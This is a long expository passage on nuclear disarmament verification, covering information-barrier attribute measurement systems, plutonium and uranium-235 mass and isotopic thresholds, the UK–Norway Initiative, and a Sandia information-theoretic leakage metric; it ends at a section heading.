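A gamma detector can estimate the age from americium-241, which forms as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Freshly purified plutonium contains almost no americium. If one ignores the much slower decay of the americium itself, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 after t years is

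2^(t/14.3) − 1.

The cutoff date was about 3.6 years before the demonstration, which gives a ratio of 0.19. Plutonium purified a year before the demonstration would have a ratio of only 0.05.

This method measures the time since the plutonium was last purified, which can be much shorter than the time since a reactor made it. Johnson lists an oxide sample that dates from before American production reactors shut down but fails the age test because it was purified in 1999. A genuine component made from repurified plutonium would fail for the same reason, even with a better detector. The team left this sample out of the demonstration because there was time for only two unclassified sources.

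Since the cutoff is a fixed date, the ratio an item needs to pass also rises every year. By August 2010 it would have reached 0.94. The machine therefore needs a clock that both sides trust. White describes a later American system that also measured age but used two weak gamma sources instead of a battery-powered clock. The short-lived source would fade faster than the long-lived one, which would show how much time had passed.

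In the oxide test, the red light came on only if the machine detected both a high α and a gamma peak at 871 keV. α is the ratio of neutrons from alpha reactions to neutrons from spontaneous fission. Theory predicts its value for pure oxide, but moisture, impurities and grain size change it, so the team measured samples of oxide and metal and set the threshold at 0.5. Physicists had long attributed the 871 keV peak to oxygen-17.

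Johnson's paper of July 2000 gives a threshold of 5 standard deviations above background for the 871 keV peak, but Johnson's slides for the demonstration give 3, the value the machine used in August. The lower threshold makes oxide easier to detect, but chance alone would produce an apparent peak about once in 740 measurements. A metal item with such a peak would still pass unless its α was also above 0.5.

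Requiring both signs protects an honest host. The aluminum in the plates, for example, gives off extra neutrons when alpha particles strike it, but the plates lack the 871 keV peak and so correctly pass the oxide test. But a cheat needs to suppress only one sign. *The 871 keV Gamma Ray From O-17* (Peurrung, Arthur and colleagues, 2001) showed that the peak indicates nitrogen and is not specific to oxide. The peak had seemed to work because oxide often contains nitrogen, from the air or from nitrate left over from processing. Oxide free of nitrogen could therefore pass as "not oxide" however high its α was. The team knew of the problem before the demonstration. Kouzes and Geelhood, who both worked on the nitrogen study, had called the oxide test an open issue in May 2000, and Johnson writes that this is why the team had to check the threshold by experiment.

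For the symmetry test, eight banks of neutron detectors surrounded the container, and each bank's count had to be within 15 percent of the average for all eight. Johnson does not explain why the limit was 15 percent. Some tolerance was probably necessary, because even a perfectly round object gives uneven counts if it stands off-center.

The symmetry test matters most if the inspector wants to know that a component is intact, because by Johnson's reasoning only shape distinguishes an intact pit from the output of the conversion plant. A pass rules out a lopsided heap of scrap, but it does not show that the item is a pit, because a ball, an upright cylinder and a round can of powder are all symmetrical about a vertical axis. Johnson notes that the team's large oxide sample normally appeared symmetrical, although the powder could shift in its container.

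### Measuring a real pit

The demonstration lasted from August 14 to 17, 2000. After the Russian visitors arrived, the operators started the machine, measured background radiation and calibrated the detectors. They then measured two unclassified sources in open mode. One source consisted of five of the plates, each weighing about 25 grams, arranged like a dumbbell. It should have failed on isotopic ratio, mass and symmetry. The other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, containing about 1.3 kilograms of plutonium, of which about 6 percent was plutonium-240. It should have passed on isotopic ratio and mass but failed the oxide test.

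The operators then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. According to White, the machine confirmed all six attributes. Next, the Russian visitors chose the oxide from the two unclassified sources, and the operators measured it again in secure mode to check that the lights showed the same results as before. Finally, the team showed that the machine shut down if someone tried to breach the information barrier, then switched the machine off and let the visitors look at the equipment up close.

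The pit measurement was good evidence that a host could protect its secrets. The visitors saw the result of a measurement on a classified weapon component, and the team released no classified data. White reports that the machine was certified for use at the American facility, whereas a prototype the same laboratories had shown in 1999 was not certified for sensitive items.

The Russian side had less reason to believe the green lights. The Americans had built the machine, chosen the pit and supplied both unclassified sources. They documented the system as if Russia were going to authenticate it, but the visit did not include a full authentication. The second oxide measurement would have exposed a machine that always showed six green lights in secure mode, but not a hidden switch that an operator used only for the pit.

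A stronger check would be for the inspector to bring an object whose contents the host does not know. Whiteson and MacArthur doubt that this is possible with plutonium, because the host must control and account for all plutonium at its facilities. They suggest that the inspector could instead examine the host's unclassified sources with independent instruments. The inspector would then know which lights to expect, but would still have to establish that the machine works the same way on secret items.

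The demonstration also did little to test the thresholds. One genuine pit passed, but a machine that rejected half of all genuine pits would still have had a 50 percent chance of passing it. Nobody presented a fake designed to pass. A round 700-gram piece of weapons-grade metal, last purified before 1997, would meet all six thresholds even if it had never been part of a weapon.

MacArthur and colleagues call the machine a prototype that needed improvement before anyone could use it under an arms control agreement. Their June 2001 design for a system at Mayak dropped age and symmetry and kept the isotopic threshold of 0.1. It also returned to testing for metal, using three indicators: α, the number of further fissions the neutrons set off, and a rough measure of the neutrons' energy. The number of further fissions helps identify metal because metal packs the plutonium atoms more closely than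 oxide does.

The design also replaced the fixed 500 grams with a percentage of each item's declared mass, though the parties had yet to set the percentage. The threshold would then be proportionally as close to the true mass for heavy items as for light ones, so a cheat could withhold less material from a heavy item and still pass. But the host would have to declare a mass that Russia considered secret, and the machine Russia eventually built used a fixed threshold of 2 kilograms.

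MacArthur and colleagues also required that genuine items pass each threshold with a confidence of 3 standard deviations. Even then, if errors in the four tests are independent, about 5 in every 1,000 genuine items would fail at least one test. These failures would be hard to tell from equipment faults. Langner and colleagues had learned from the American demonstrations that such faults can be very difficult to trace behind an information barrier.

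## The 2013 decision to declassify a 500-gram threshold for uranium-235

The Los Alamos team could publish its plutonium threshold because the American government had already declassified a statement about its pits. Warheads can also contain highly enriched uranium, whose key isotope is uranium-235. The US Department of Energy declassified a 500-gram threshold for that isotope on October 21, 2013, according to *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In *Declassification Determination*, the official William Eckroade wrote that "a 500 gram U-235 mass detection threshold may be used" for research on verifying warheads and their components. According to a note underneath, the results of measuring actual weapon components remain classified.

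Even a round-number threshold can be secret, because a host's choice of number hints at what its warheads contain. Eckroade's 2013 decision removed the 500-gram threshold for uranium-235 from the category of Restricted Data.

### The legal test

Section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets out two routes to declassification. Under subsection (a), the Department of Energy can release data if publication poses no "undue risk" to the common defense and security. Under subsection (c), if the data mainly concerns the military use of atomic weapons, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense must jointly decide that publication poses no "unreasonable risk." The President decides if they disagree.

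Eckroade cites subsection (c) but uses the "undue risk" wording of subsection (a), and the page has no Defense Department signature. Section 142 defines neither that phrase nor its counterpart in subsection (c). Mixing the two subsections may have made no practical difference, but it leaves unclear whether the Defense Department had to agree.

The Department of Energy's rules put the burden of argument on those who wanted to keep the number secret. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) assigned declassification decisions to the Chief Health, Safety and Security Officer, in whose office Eckroade was a principal deputy. Under its criteria for evaluating Restricted Data, that officer could keep data secret only if someone could identify and describe the undue risk from releasing it. If there was significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the officer had to declassify the data.

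Eckroade gives no reason for choosing 500 grams. The figure matches the plutonium threshold of 2000, and copying it had the advantage that outsiders could learn less from it than from a number based on particular uranium components. The only comparable figure on the FAS list is 105 times larger. In August 2014 the department declassified the fact that 52.5 kilograms of uranium-235 is enough for a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another. However, this simple design is a poor guide to the contents of a modern warhead.

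### A public threshold and a secret result

Declassifying a fact does not declassify everything connected with it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) explains that a document containing a newly released fact may stay classified because of its other contents, and many decisions list exceptions. Once a fact is released, officials no longer have to black it out, and authors can use it freely in new unclassified documents, as FAS notes in *Nuclear Weapon Declassification Decisions, 2011-2015*. After October 2013, a laboratory could therefore publish a design for a machine that tests for 500 grams of uranium-235, but not the machine's results from testing a real component.

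The reason is that a result reveals something about a weapon, while the threshold only describes how the machine works. Suppose a host measures three types of component with a perfectly accurate machine and announces that types A and B passed and type C failed. Anyone who knows the threshold then knows that A and B each contain at least 500 grams of uranium-235 and that C contains less. This could show which designs rely on uranium, which nobody could work out from the threshold alone.

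Publishing the threshold can make the result more sensitive. An outsider who sees a green light learns that the mass is at least 500 grams, whereas they would learn very little about the mass if the threshold were secret.

The plutonium test of 2000 avoided this difficulty because a pass on mass revealed only what was already public about American pits. MacArthur and colleagues could therefore design their 2001 system for Mayak to produce unclassified results from unclassified thresholds. Eckroade's decision contains no similar statement about uranium components, and it makes no exception for a result reported only as pass or fail. It also permits the 500-gram threshold only for research. American officials would need at least one more decision before they could show a foreign inspector the result of a uranium test on a real component.

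### Why uranium-235 is harder to measure than plutonium

Uranium emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium. *Uranium Mass Attribute System (UMAS) Study* (Knowles, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a metal ball containing 500 grams of uranium-235 and 55 grams of uranium-238, which emits about 0.9 neutrons a second, mostly from the uranium-238. The same threshold mass of weapons-grade plutonium, with 25 grams of plutonium-240, emits about 25,500 neutrons a second.

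Cosmic rays produce a steady background of 0.01 to 0.02 neutrons per square centimeter per second. Neutrons from the uranium ball are only about as numerous as this background at 2 centimeters from the ball. At 6 inches, the closest distance the study allowed, the background would be roughly 30 to 65 times stronger than the ball's signal. Neutrons from any plutonium nearby would mask that signal completely.

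Gamma rays are little help if the uranium is shielded. In the study's simulations, 320,000 of uranium-235's main gamma rays, at 186 keV, left the ball each second, and a quarter inch of lead reduced that to 63. Uranium also blocks its own rays, so beyond a thickness of about 2.6 millimeters, extra uranium adds less than 0.1 percent to the signal.

The ball in the example has a radius of about 19 millimeters, so a detector picks up radiation only from its outer layer. A hollow shell of the same size, 2.6 millimeters thick, would contain only about 180 grams of uranium-235 but produce almost the same signal at 186 keV. A machine that relied on the strength of this signal could not distinguish the shell from the solid ball, although only the ball contains 500 grams.

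One remedy is active interrogation, in which an outside neutron source triggers fissions in the uranium. With a generator that produces 10 million neutrons a second, the number of fissions in the ball rises from about 0.35 a second to 1,300. But these fast neutrons also split uranium-238. In simulations by Knowles and colleagues, the ball gives off only about 13 percent more neutrons than an equal-sized ball of depleted uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238. If the measurement missed this small difference, inspectors could accept depleted uranium as weapons material. Some radioactive sources, such as a mixture of americium and lithium, reduce the problem because their neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than uranium-238.

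### Eight ways to test for 500 grams

Knowles and colleagues compared eight combinations of equipment that could be ready within four years and complete a measurement in under an hour. They used seven unclassified test objects, each with the same uranium ball but different packing: none, lead, plastic, a neutron-absorbing cement, or some mixture of these. The packing changed the number of 186 keV rays by a factor of about 15,000. The team discussed what each combination could do and scored it from 0 to 5 on six criteria, including cost, safety and protection of secrets. They did not build or simulate the complete systems.

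The table shows how many of the seven objects the team judged each combination could confirm, and each combination's average score. The last column uses weights from a survey of arms control experts.

| Gamma detector | Neutron detector | Outside neutron source | Objects confirmed | Score, equal weights | Score, expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium iodide | Portable counter | Generator | 1 to 3 | 2.83 | 2.76 |
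| Germanium | Imaging system | Generator | 7 | 2.50 | 2.65 |
| Germanium | Portable counter | Generator | 3 | 2.67 | 2.59 |
| Sodium iodide | Enclosed counter | Radioactive | 7 | 2.67 | 2.59 |
| Germanium | None | None | 0 | 3.00 | 2.53 |
| Germanium | Liquid scintillator | None | 0 to 2 | 2.67 | 2.47 |
| Germanium | Enclosed counter | Radioactive | 7 | 2.50 | 2.41 |
| Germanium | Liquid scintillator | Radioactive | 7 | 2.50 | 2.41 |

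With equal weights, the winner was a germanium detector used alone, which could not confirm any of the seven objects. It scored well because it was cheap, simple and nearly ready. With the expert weights it fell to fifth, but the ability to do the job still counted for less than a third of the score, and a treaty negotiator might well treat that ability as a minimum requirement. The team recommended the top two combinations in the table. The first might confirm only the bare ball. The second could confirm all seven objects, but it does so by imaging the item's interior, so the information barrier would have to conceal much more. No such barrier yet exists for either system.

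The study also shows how researchers can publish results while keeping the details of the tested items secret. The team devised a second set of hypothetical items, eight above the threshold and six below it, and described them in a separate classified document. The public report gives each item a label, such as P3 or F2, and states how well each combination of equipment would handle it, so readers can learn about the equipment without being able to connect a result to a weapon design.

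The team judged that all eight combinations would correctly reject all six items below the threshold. This included the germanium detector that could not confirm any of the seven unclassified objects. A machine that rejects nearly everything will also reject fakes, so the result is less reassuring than it seems. Outsiders also cannot tell how well the six items were designed to fool a detector.

Knowles and colleagues conclude that the test would be simplest after dismantlement, when only a container surrounds the uranium. But by then the inspector would have had to rely on other evidence for most of the warhead's life.

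### TRADS and the minimum mass of plutonium

Plutonium can pose the same problem if the inspector measures only gamma rays, as the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) does. Sandia National Laboratories developed TRADS in 1999. It uses a single germanium detector and, unlike a neutron multiplicity counter, doesn't have to surround the item. The equipment runs on batteries, fits on a cart, and can measure a complete warhead from a meter away in ten minutes.

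The detector cannot determine the true mass without knowing the plutonium's shape and shielding, which are secret. In *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, Mitchell and Tolk (2000) therefore calculate the smallest mass that could have produced the measured spectrum. Their model assumes that the plutonium absorbs none of its own gamma rays and that a uniform layer of other material lies in front of it. The software adjusts the amount of plutonium and the type and thickness of the layer until the calculated spectrum fits the measured one. It uses both the peaks and the gamma rays that lost a little energy by scattering on the way out, since a thicker layer scatters more of them.

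Sandia's TRADS system estimates mass well for thin pieces but poorly for thick ones. For a plate 2.3 millimeters thick with 375 grams of plutonium-239, it gave about 330 grams, or 12 percent too little. For a solid ball containing 2,230 grams, it gave only 290 grams.

A 500-gram threshold would therefore reject the ball even though it contains more than four times that amount. If the parties lowered the threshold to 250 grams so that the ball would pass, a cheat could use a thin plate with about 285 grams and keep 87 percent of the plutonium. A better information barrier would not help, because the measurement itself makes the low threshold necessary. Mitchell and Tolk accept that the threshold may have to be far below the true mass, and *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) repeats the warning. A threshold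 set just below the estimate for a particular component could also reveal something about its thickness to anyone who knew its true mass.

TRADS errs on the low side only if its assumptions hold. A joint American and British report from the US National Nuclear Security Administration describes the estimate as "crucially dependent" on assumptions about the object. A 2011 exercise had demonstrated this dependence. In it, the two countries rehearsed dismantling a mock warhead that contained real fissile material.

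### The Fission Meter

The same exercise included a neutron system built around the Fission Meter, a portable commercial counter designed for tasks such as detecting smuggled nuclear material. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote software that shows only whether the mass is above or below an agreed threshold (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2018, *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System*). The laboratory tested improved versions with British colleagues in 2013 and 2014.

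Unlike full multiplicity counting, the system uses only two measurements, the total neutron count and the excess of neutrons that arrive close together. The software therefore assumes the plutonium is metal, with no extra neutrons from oxide, and estimates the detector's efficiency from its distance and the time the neutrons take to slow down.

The result is a mass of plutonium-240. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a 500-gram threshold for weapons-grade plutonium, which corresponds to about 25 grams of plutonium-240. This conversion is reliable only if a gamma detector also checks the isotopic ratio. A sample with 25 percent plutonium-240 would contain 25 grams of it at a total mass of only 100 grams.

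In the 2013 tests, the estimates were 30 percent too high. At a threshold of 25 grams, this error would let an item with about 19 grams pass, equivalent to about 385 grams of weapons-grade plutonium. The team scaled the results down and obtained an average of 106 grams, against a true value of 105, with a standard deviation of 10 grams. Later analysis suggested that the detector was slightly more efficient than the software assumed. The team could correct the results because it knew the true mass. An inspector who saw only a pass or fail would not know the true mass and could not tell that the estimates were too high.

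The system also did not fully protect secrets. It hid the mass from the display but left the measurement file on the computer, and Kerr and colleagues left certification and authentication for later. The display also showed graphs without numbers on their axes, to reassure the user that the detector was working. The team noted that a future version could drop the graphs if they revealed too much.

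The United States and Britain could tolerate such gaps because a 1958 agreement allows them to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons. If a barrier failed, the secrets would still reach only people authorized to see them. This let the two countries try their instruments on real warheads and components in other joint campaigns without first deciding whether a pass or fail was safe to show anyone else.

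## The UK–Norway Initiative and a threshold shared with a state without nuclear weapons

Since 2007 Britain and Norway have studied together how inspectors could verify the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) call this work, the UK–Norway Initiative, the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to collaborate in the field. Britain has no agreement with Norway like the one that lets it share warhead secrets with the United States, and Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help Norway acquire nuclear weapons.

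The Norwegian researchers wanted to know how a country like theirs could add to confidence in another state's disarmament. Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, asked whether everyone else should just trust the nuclear-weapon states to disarm, and whether they had a choice. Britain also had domestic reasons for taking part. In March 2007 more than a quarter of Labour members of parliament voted against their own government's plan to keep nuclear weapons. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, argues that verification research helped the party's leaders win over such sceptics, but doubts that this was the whole motive.

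### What the inspector must not learn

A government can release a secret number once it judges the risk acceptable, as the US Department of Energy did with its 500-gram threshold for uranium-235. Britain has less freedom to share such a number with Norway under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if British officials trust Norway.

The two countries designed their machine together, so the Norwegian engineers would know every number in its software, including the threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by Norway and the United Kingdom, states that the partners never discussed or used proliferative information, "either explicitly or tacitly." A tacit leak would be easy to cause. Suppose a Norwegian engineer proposed a maximum isotopic ratio of 0.05, and a British colleague who knew the true value for British warheads objected but accepted 0.07. The Norwegians could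 then guess that the true value lay between 0.05 and 0.07. It is safer to take the threshold from a public source, such as a general definition of weapons-grade plutonium, and not discuss real warheads.

The choice of attribute can also reveal sensitive information. A test for an unusual material would suggest that the weapon contains it, and a list of the properties that distinguish a working pit from a lump of plutonium is partly a list of what a bomb builder has to get right. Many weapons are already widely known to contain plutonium with little plutonium-240, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from tests for these two properties. A mass threshold could reveal more, because if the host insisted on a very low one, the inspector might infer that some working design needs only a little more plutonium than that.

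The exact isotopic ratio can also be sensitive. It can help identify the reactor that made the plutonium, and *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) notes that the ratio can affect a weapon's reliability.

An inspector from a state without nuclear weapons also starts with less knowledge. American and Russian specialists can compare a proposed test with what they know of their own pits, but Norway has none. Göttsche and Kirchner therefore favor methods that need few assumptions about the item and no calibration against a real weapon component.

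### A cobalt source in place of a bomb

In their first exercise, the partners swapped roles. Norway played "Torland," a nuclear-weapon state that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs, and Britain played "Luvania," a non-nuclear state that Torland had invited to verify the dismantlement of one of them. The exercise took place in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway and used no nuclear weapon or plutonium. A source of cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope with many civilian uses, stood in for the bomb's pit.

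The partners built two prototypes of an information barrier, to a joint design, for the main exercise in June 2009. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes the country's warheads, built one, and two Norwegian institutes built the other. Each had a germanium gamma detector and an electronic unit with a red and a green light. Green meant the container held the declared type of radioactive material, and red meant the material was absent or there was too little of it. The unit deleted its data as soon as it showed the result.

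Both prototypes worked during the exercise, but cobalt-60 is a far easier target than plutonium. It emits two strong gamma rays, at 1,173 and 1,332 keV, which are well separated in a spectrum. The exercise also had no isotopic ratio to measure, so it could not show how well the machine would compare a secret value with a threshold. Any sufficiently strong cobalt-60 source would presumably have turned the light green.

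The exercise was more useful as a test of joint design. The partners used standard commercial parts and divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module and could then examine the one removed. Afterward, the inspector could check every module except the one that had processed the data, presumably because it might still hold traces of secret readings. During the exercise, the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment the host supplied.

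Later the partners wrote the software twice, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, a programming language that people can read fairly easily. A separate program, the compiler, has to translate it into machine code, so an inspector would have to trust the compiler too. The other version is in assembly code, which is much closer to what the processor executes but takes more work to read.

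### Plutonium and an upside-down ratio

After 2010 the partners adapted the machine to plutonium. In autumn 2012 they tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and varied in their isotopic ratios. Göttsche and Kirchner describe the results as "rather satisfactory," with some bias. The partners then improved the analysis and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognized plutonium standards.

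Norway and the United Kingdom used these tests to estimate how often the machine would give false results in a laboratory, but their 2015 paper gives neither those rates nor the threshold, which it describes only as "agreed." Without these figures, an outsider cannot work out how often an honest host's plutonium would fail or how far a substitute could differ from weapons-grade plutonium and still pass.

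The paper also uses the inverse of the usual ratio. The UK–Norway machine divides plutonium-239 by plutonium-240 and requires a result above its threshold, whereas the American and Russian machines divided plutonium-240 by plutonium-239 and required a result below 0.1. The table gives both forms for values from the earlier machines and their test materials.

| Plutonium | Pu-240 / Pu-239 | Pu-239 / Pu-240 |
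|---|---|---|
| American weapons-grade item | 0.064 | 15.6 |
| American limit for weapons-grade | 0.075 | 13.3 |
| Threshold in the earlier machines | 0.1 | 10 |
| Plutonium-aluminum plates | 0.1364 | 7.3 |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | 0.25 | 4 |

The two forms are equivalent as long as everyone knows which one is in use. If a programmer entered 0.1 as the minimum in the inverse form, every material in the table would pass.

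### How the machine finds the ratio

The partners published their algorithm on the Initiative's website. According to Göttsche and Kirchner, it follows the same general method as Pu600, an American program written for work with Russia, which analyzes the gamma rays near 640 keV. The method has five steps:

1. The detector records a gamma spectrum.
2. The software looks for the peaks of plutonium-239 to confirm that plutonium is present.
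3. It fits curves to the overlapping peaks near 640 keV, which separates the counts from plutonium-239, plutonium-240 and americium-241.
4. It converts the counts for the two plutonium isotopes into relative amounts, because a gram of one emits more of these rays than a gram of the other.
5. It divides one amount by the other, compares the result with the threshold and turns on the green or the red light.

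The fourth step needs some arithmetic, which Haugstad (2012), in *Estimering av fissilt materiale i kjernevåpen basert på passive gamma- og nøytronmålinger*, sets out in a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, one of the Initiative's partners. Let N be the number of counts in an isotope's peak and e the number of those rays that a gram of the isotope emits each second. For peaks close together in energy, absorption nearly cancels out, and the ratio of the masses is

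M₂₄₀ / M₂₃₉ = (N₂₄₀ / N₂₃₉) × (e₂₃₉ / e₂₄₀).

Haugstad suggests, as one pair of peaks, 642 keV for plutonium-240 and 652 keV for plutonium-239. The emission probabilities in the report and the isotopes' half-lives imply that a gram of plutonium-240 emits about 7.2 times as many gamma rays at 642 keV as a gram of plutonium-239 emits at 652 keV. If the detector records 4,600 counts in the first peak and 10,000 in the second, the mass ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.46 / 7.2, or about 0.064. The inverse ratio, plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, is about 15.6.

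The equation does not depend on the pit's shape, so it suits an inspector who may not know that shape. But Göttsche and Kirchner warn that because plutonium absorbs so many of its own rays, the measured ratio describes the surface and could mislead if the plutonium inside had a different composition.

The method also works best after dismantlement. Haugstad calculated how much the other parts of a warhead would block plutonium-239's gamma rays at 375 keV. With a design like the Nagasaki bomb, even an ideal detector would record roughly one ray every 100,000 hours, before allowing for absorption in the plutonium itself. A more modern design might let through one ray in 100,000 or one in 10 billion, depending on the metal around the pit. Rays near 640 keV penetrate better, but plutonium emits fewer of them. Haugstad therefore concludes that inspectors should make such measurements only on the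 bare pit.

### Norwegian checks of the algorithm

Norwegian researchers later returned to the plutonium measurements taken during the machine's development. In *Investigating the method of UK*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) examined how robust and sensitive the algorithm was, especially in finding the isotopic ratio. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how it fits peaks. They also concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and analyzed how other radioactive sources could distort the result.

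Background counts can change whether an item passes. In the example above, suppose the software mistook 1,000 background counts for part of the plutonium-240 peak. The peak would then appear to hold 5,600 counts, and the ratio would rise from 0.064 to 0.078. An honest host would still pass at a threshold of 0.1 but would fail at the American limit of 0.075.

A cheat would want the opposite error. For every 10,000 counts in the plutonium-239 peak at 652 keV, reactor-grade plutonium with a ratio of 0.25 gives about 18,000 counts at 642 keV. To bring the ratio down to 0.1, a hidden source would have to add 15,000 false counts to the plutonium-239 peak. Plutonium with a ratio of 0.11 would need only 1,000. Setting the threshold far from the material it should exclude therefore gives some protection against spoofing as well as chance errors.

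Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the algorithm on gamma measurements of spent reactor fuel and compared it with PC-FRAM, an established program for plutonium analysis. Spent fuel is a demanding test because it contains many other radioactive isotopes, including cesium-137, which has a strong peak at 662 keV. The two programs agreed well overall, but some results differed, partly because of the other isotopes and partly because the programs use different regions of the spectrum. Spent power-reactor fuel usually fails a weapons-grade threshold by a wide margin, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform on weapons plutonium or on items close to the threshold.

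### The missing mass threshold

The UK–Norway machine does not test mass, and the two governments' working papers do not explain why. Haugstad writes that the project had assumed inspectors would want some confirmation of the amount of fissile material, because without it neither they nor the wider world could be fully confident that a real weapon had been dismantled.

One likely reason is that a mass test would have had to measure neutrons as well as gamma rays, and a neutron counter large enough to surround a container would have been hard to reconcile with the partners' aim of a light, cheap, battery-powered machine. Secrecy may have been another reason. Haugstad shows that gamma and neutron measurements together could give a good estimate of the mass of a bare pit, but could also reveal the radius and thickness of a hollow sphere. A failure of the information barrier could then expose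 the pit's design to a country that Britain must not help to build nuclear weapons.

Britain had the expertise. In an earlier study, AWE judged that radiation measurements could provide quantitative information about the fissile material in some plutonium warheads. British scientists also helped test the Fission Meter system that Kerr and colleagues describe, but they did so with American partners who were allowed to see the secret data if the barrier failed.

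Without a mass threshold, a very small amount of plutonium might pass. Göttsche and Kirchner report a measurement of a weapons-grade source containing 12.5 grams of plutonium, in which all the peaks needed for the isotopic ratio were visible through 2 millimeters of lead. The UK–Norway machine may need a stronger signal. But if it accepted 12.5 grams, a host could divide 4 kilograms of plutonium among 320 containers and all of them would pass. With an accurate test and a 500-gram threshold, at most eight containers could pass.

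Haugstad proposes a partial remedy that uses only gamma rays. Since most of the rays come from the surface, their number gives a good estimate of a bare pit's outer radius. The machine could reject an implausibly small pit, although it could not distinguish a thick shell from a thin one. Setting the limit requires an estimate of the smallest plausible pit, which Haugstad worked out from published models. Britain could hardly have confirmed or corrected that estimate without giving away design information, so an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons might have to accept a limit that nobody with direct knowledge could confirm.

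Inspectors can make up for some of the loss by following the item from the start. In the 2009 exercise, they checked the dismantlement area for hidden radioactive material, then monitored the people, equipment and containers going in and out, except for sealed containers declared to hold the weapon or its parts. They put seals on containers and mixed glitter into an adhesive on each seal to create a random pattern that would be hard to copy. They had less need to weigh the plutonium at the end if nobody could remove it unnoticed.

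This depends on good access, which the inspectors lacked in a second exercise, at an AWE site in December 2010. Britain was now the host and Norway the inspector. The Norwegians received no building plans and could not move around freely, so they could not identify the routes someone might use to remove material. The host also refused to discuss how its containers were made, and the inspectors could not judge how easily Britain might deceive the radiation detector.

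Even perfect seals would show only that the final item was the one the inspectors had first seen. At a 2011 workshop in London, delegates from 12 non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States discussed how to establish that an item is genuine when it enters the inspection system, which they called the initialization problem. The UK–Norway machine can help by confirming that the item contains weapons-grade plutonium, but a small piece of that plutonium is not necessarily a pit. AWE adds that even proving that an item is a real warhead would not prove that it came from the stockpile the host had promised to reduce.

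### From two countries to several

As of 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom still regarded the machine as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. They had tested it on plutonium of known composition but had not yet settled how to interpret a green or red light when the composition was unknown.

Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, reported that Britain and Norway were looking into a small multilateral partnership and that many approaches remained unexplored. Britain later worked with Sweden as well, and joined the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership and the larger International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States had launched in 2015. Plant contrasts this growing body of research with the warhead cuts Britain had made by 2019, all without outside verification. Those cuts left Britain with the smallest stockpile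 of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

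## How much a pass or fail reveals: the Sandia calculation of 2020

Even a red or green light reveals something about the item, but the field had no agreed way to measure how much. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues complained that verification had no equivalent of miles per gallon (*Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, 2020). Someone offered two information barriers could not tell which leaked less. The same four researchers, at Sandia National Laboratories, proposed a measure in a companion paper, *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* (Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, 2020). It expresses leakage, meaning what the inspector learns about a protected quantity, in bits.

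### Uncertainty in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy measures the average uncertainty about an unknown quantity X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value x. Before a toss, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

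When the inspector sees a result y, each probability p(x) changes to p(x|y), the probability of x given that result. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of the change:

D(y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂ [p(x|y) / p(x)].

Suppose an inspector thinks a container is equally likely to hold either of two isotopes, and a green light changes the probabilities to 80 percent for one and 20 percent for the other. The divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.28 bits. A light that identified the isotope with certainty would give 1 bit.

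Mutual information is the average of these divergences over all possible results, weighted by how likely the inspector thought each one was:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(y) D(y).

Mutual information is the average fall in the entropy of X when an inspector sees the light Y, so it measures how much the inspector can expect to learn about X from the light.

### Why a useful barrier leaks

A perfect barrier would leave the inspector's beliefs about the protected fact X unchanged whichever light Y came on. X and Y would then be statistically independent, so that p(X|Y) = p(X). But the light has to depend on the container's contents, and the host's secrets are also facts about those contents. Reinhardt and colleagues call this conflict the central dilemma of barrier design. In a mass test, for example, the result depends on the quantity the host wants to hide.

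The leakage also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand, which the host cannot know. The host could guess, or could assume that the inspector considers every possibility equally likely. Reinhardt and colleagues reject both approaches because they want the two sides to calculate the figure together, and they think both could agree to limit the worst case. Their metric is therefore the largest mutual information that any set of prior beliefs f could produce:

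I* = max over f of I(Q; Y),

where Q is the protected fact. To calculate it, the parties need a list of what the container might hold and the probability that each possibility turns the light green. They can find these probabilities from simulations or from tests on objects that are not secret.

### Two isotopes and six containers

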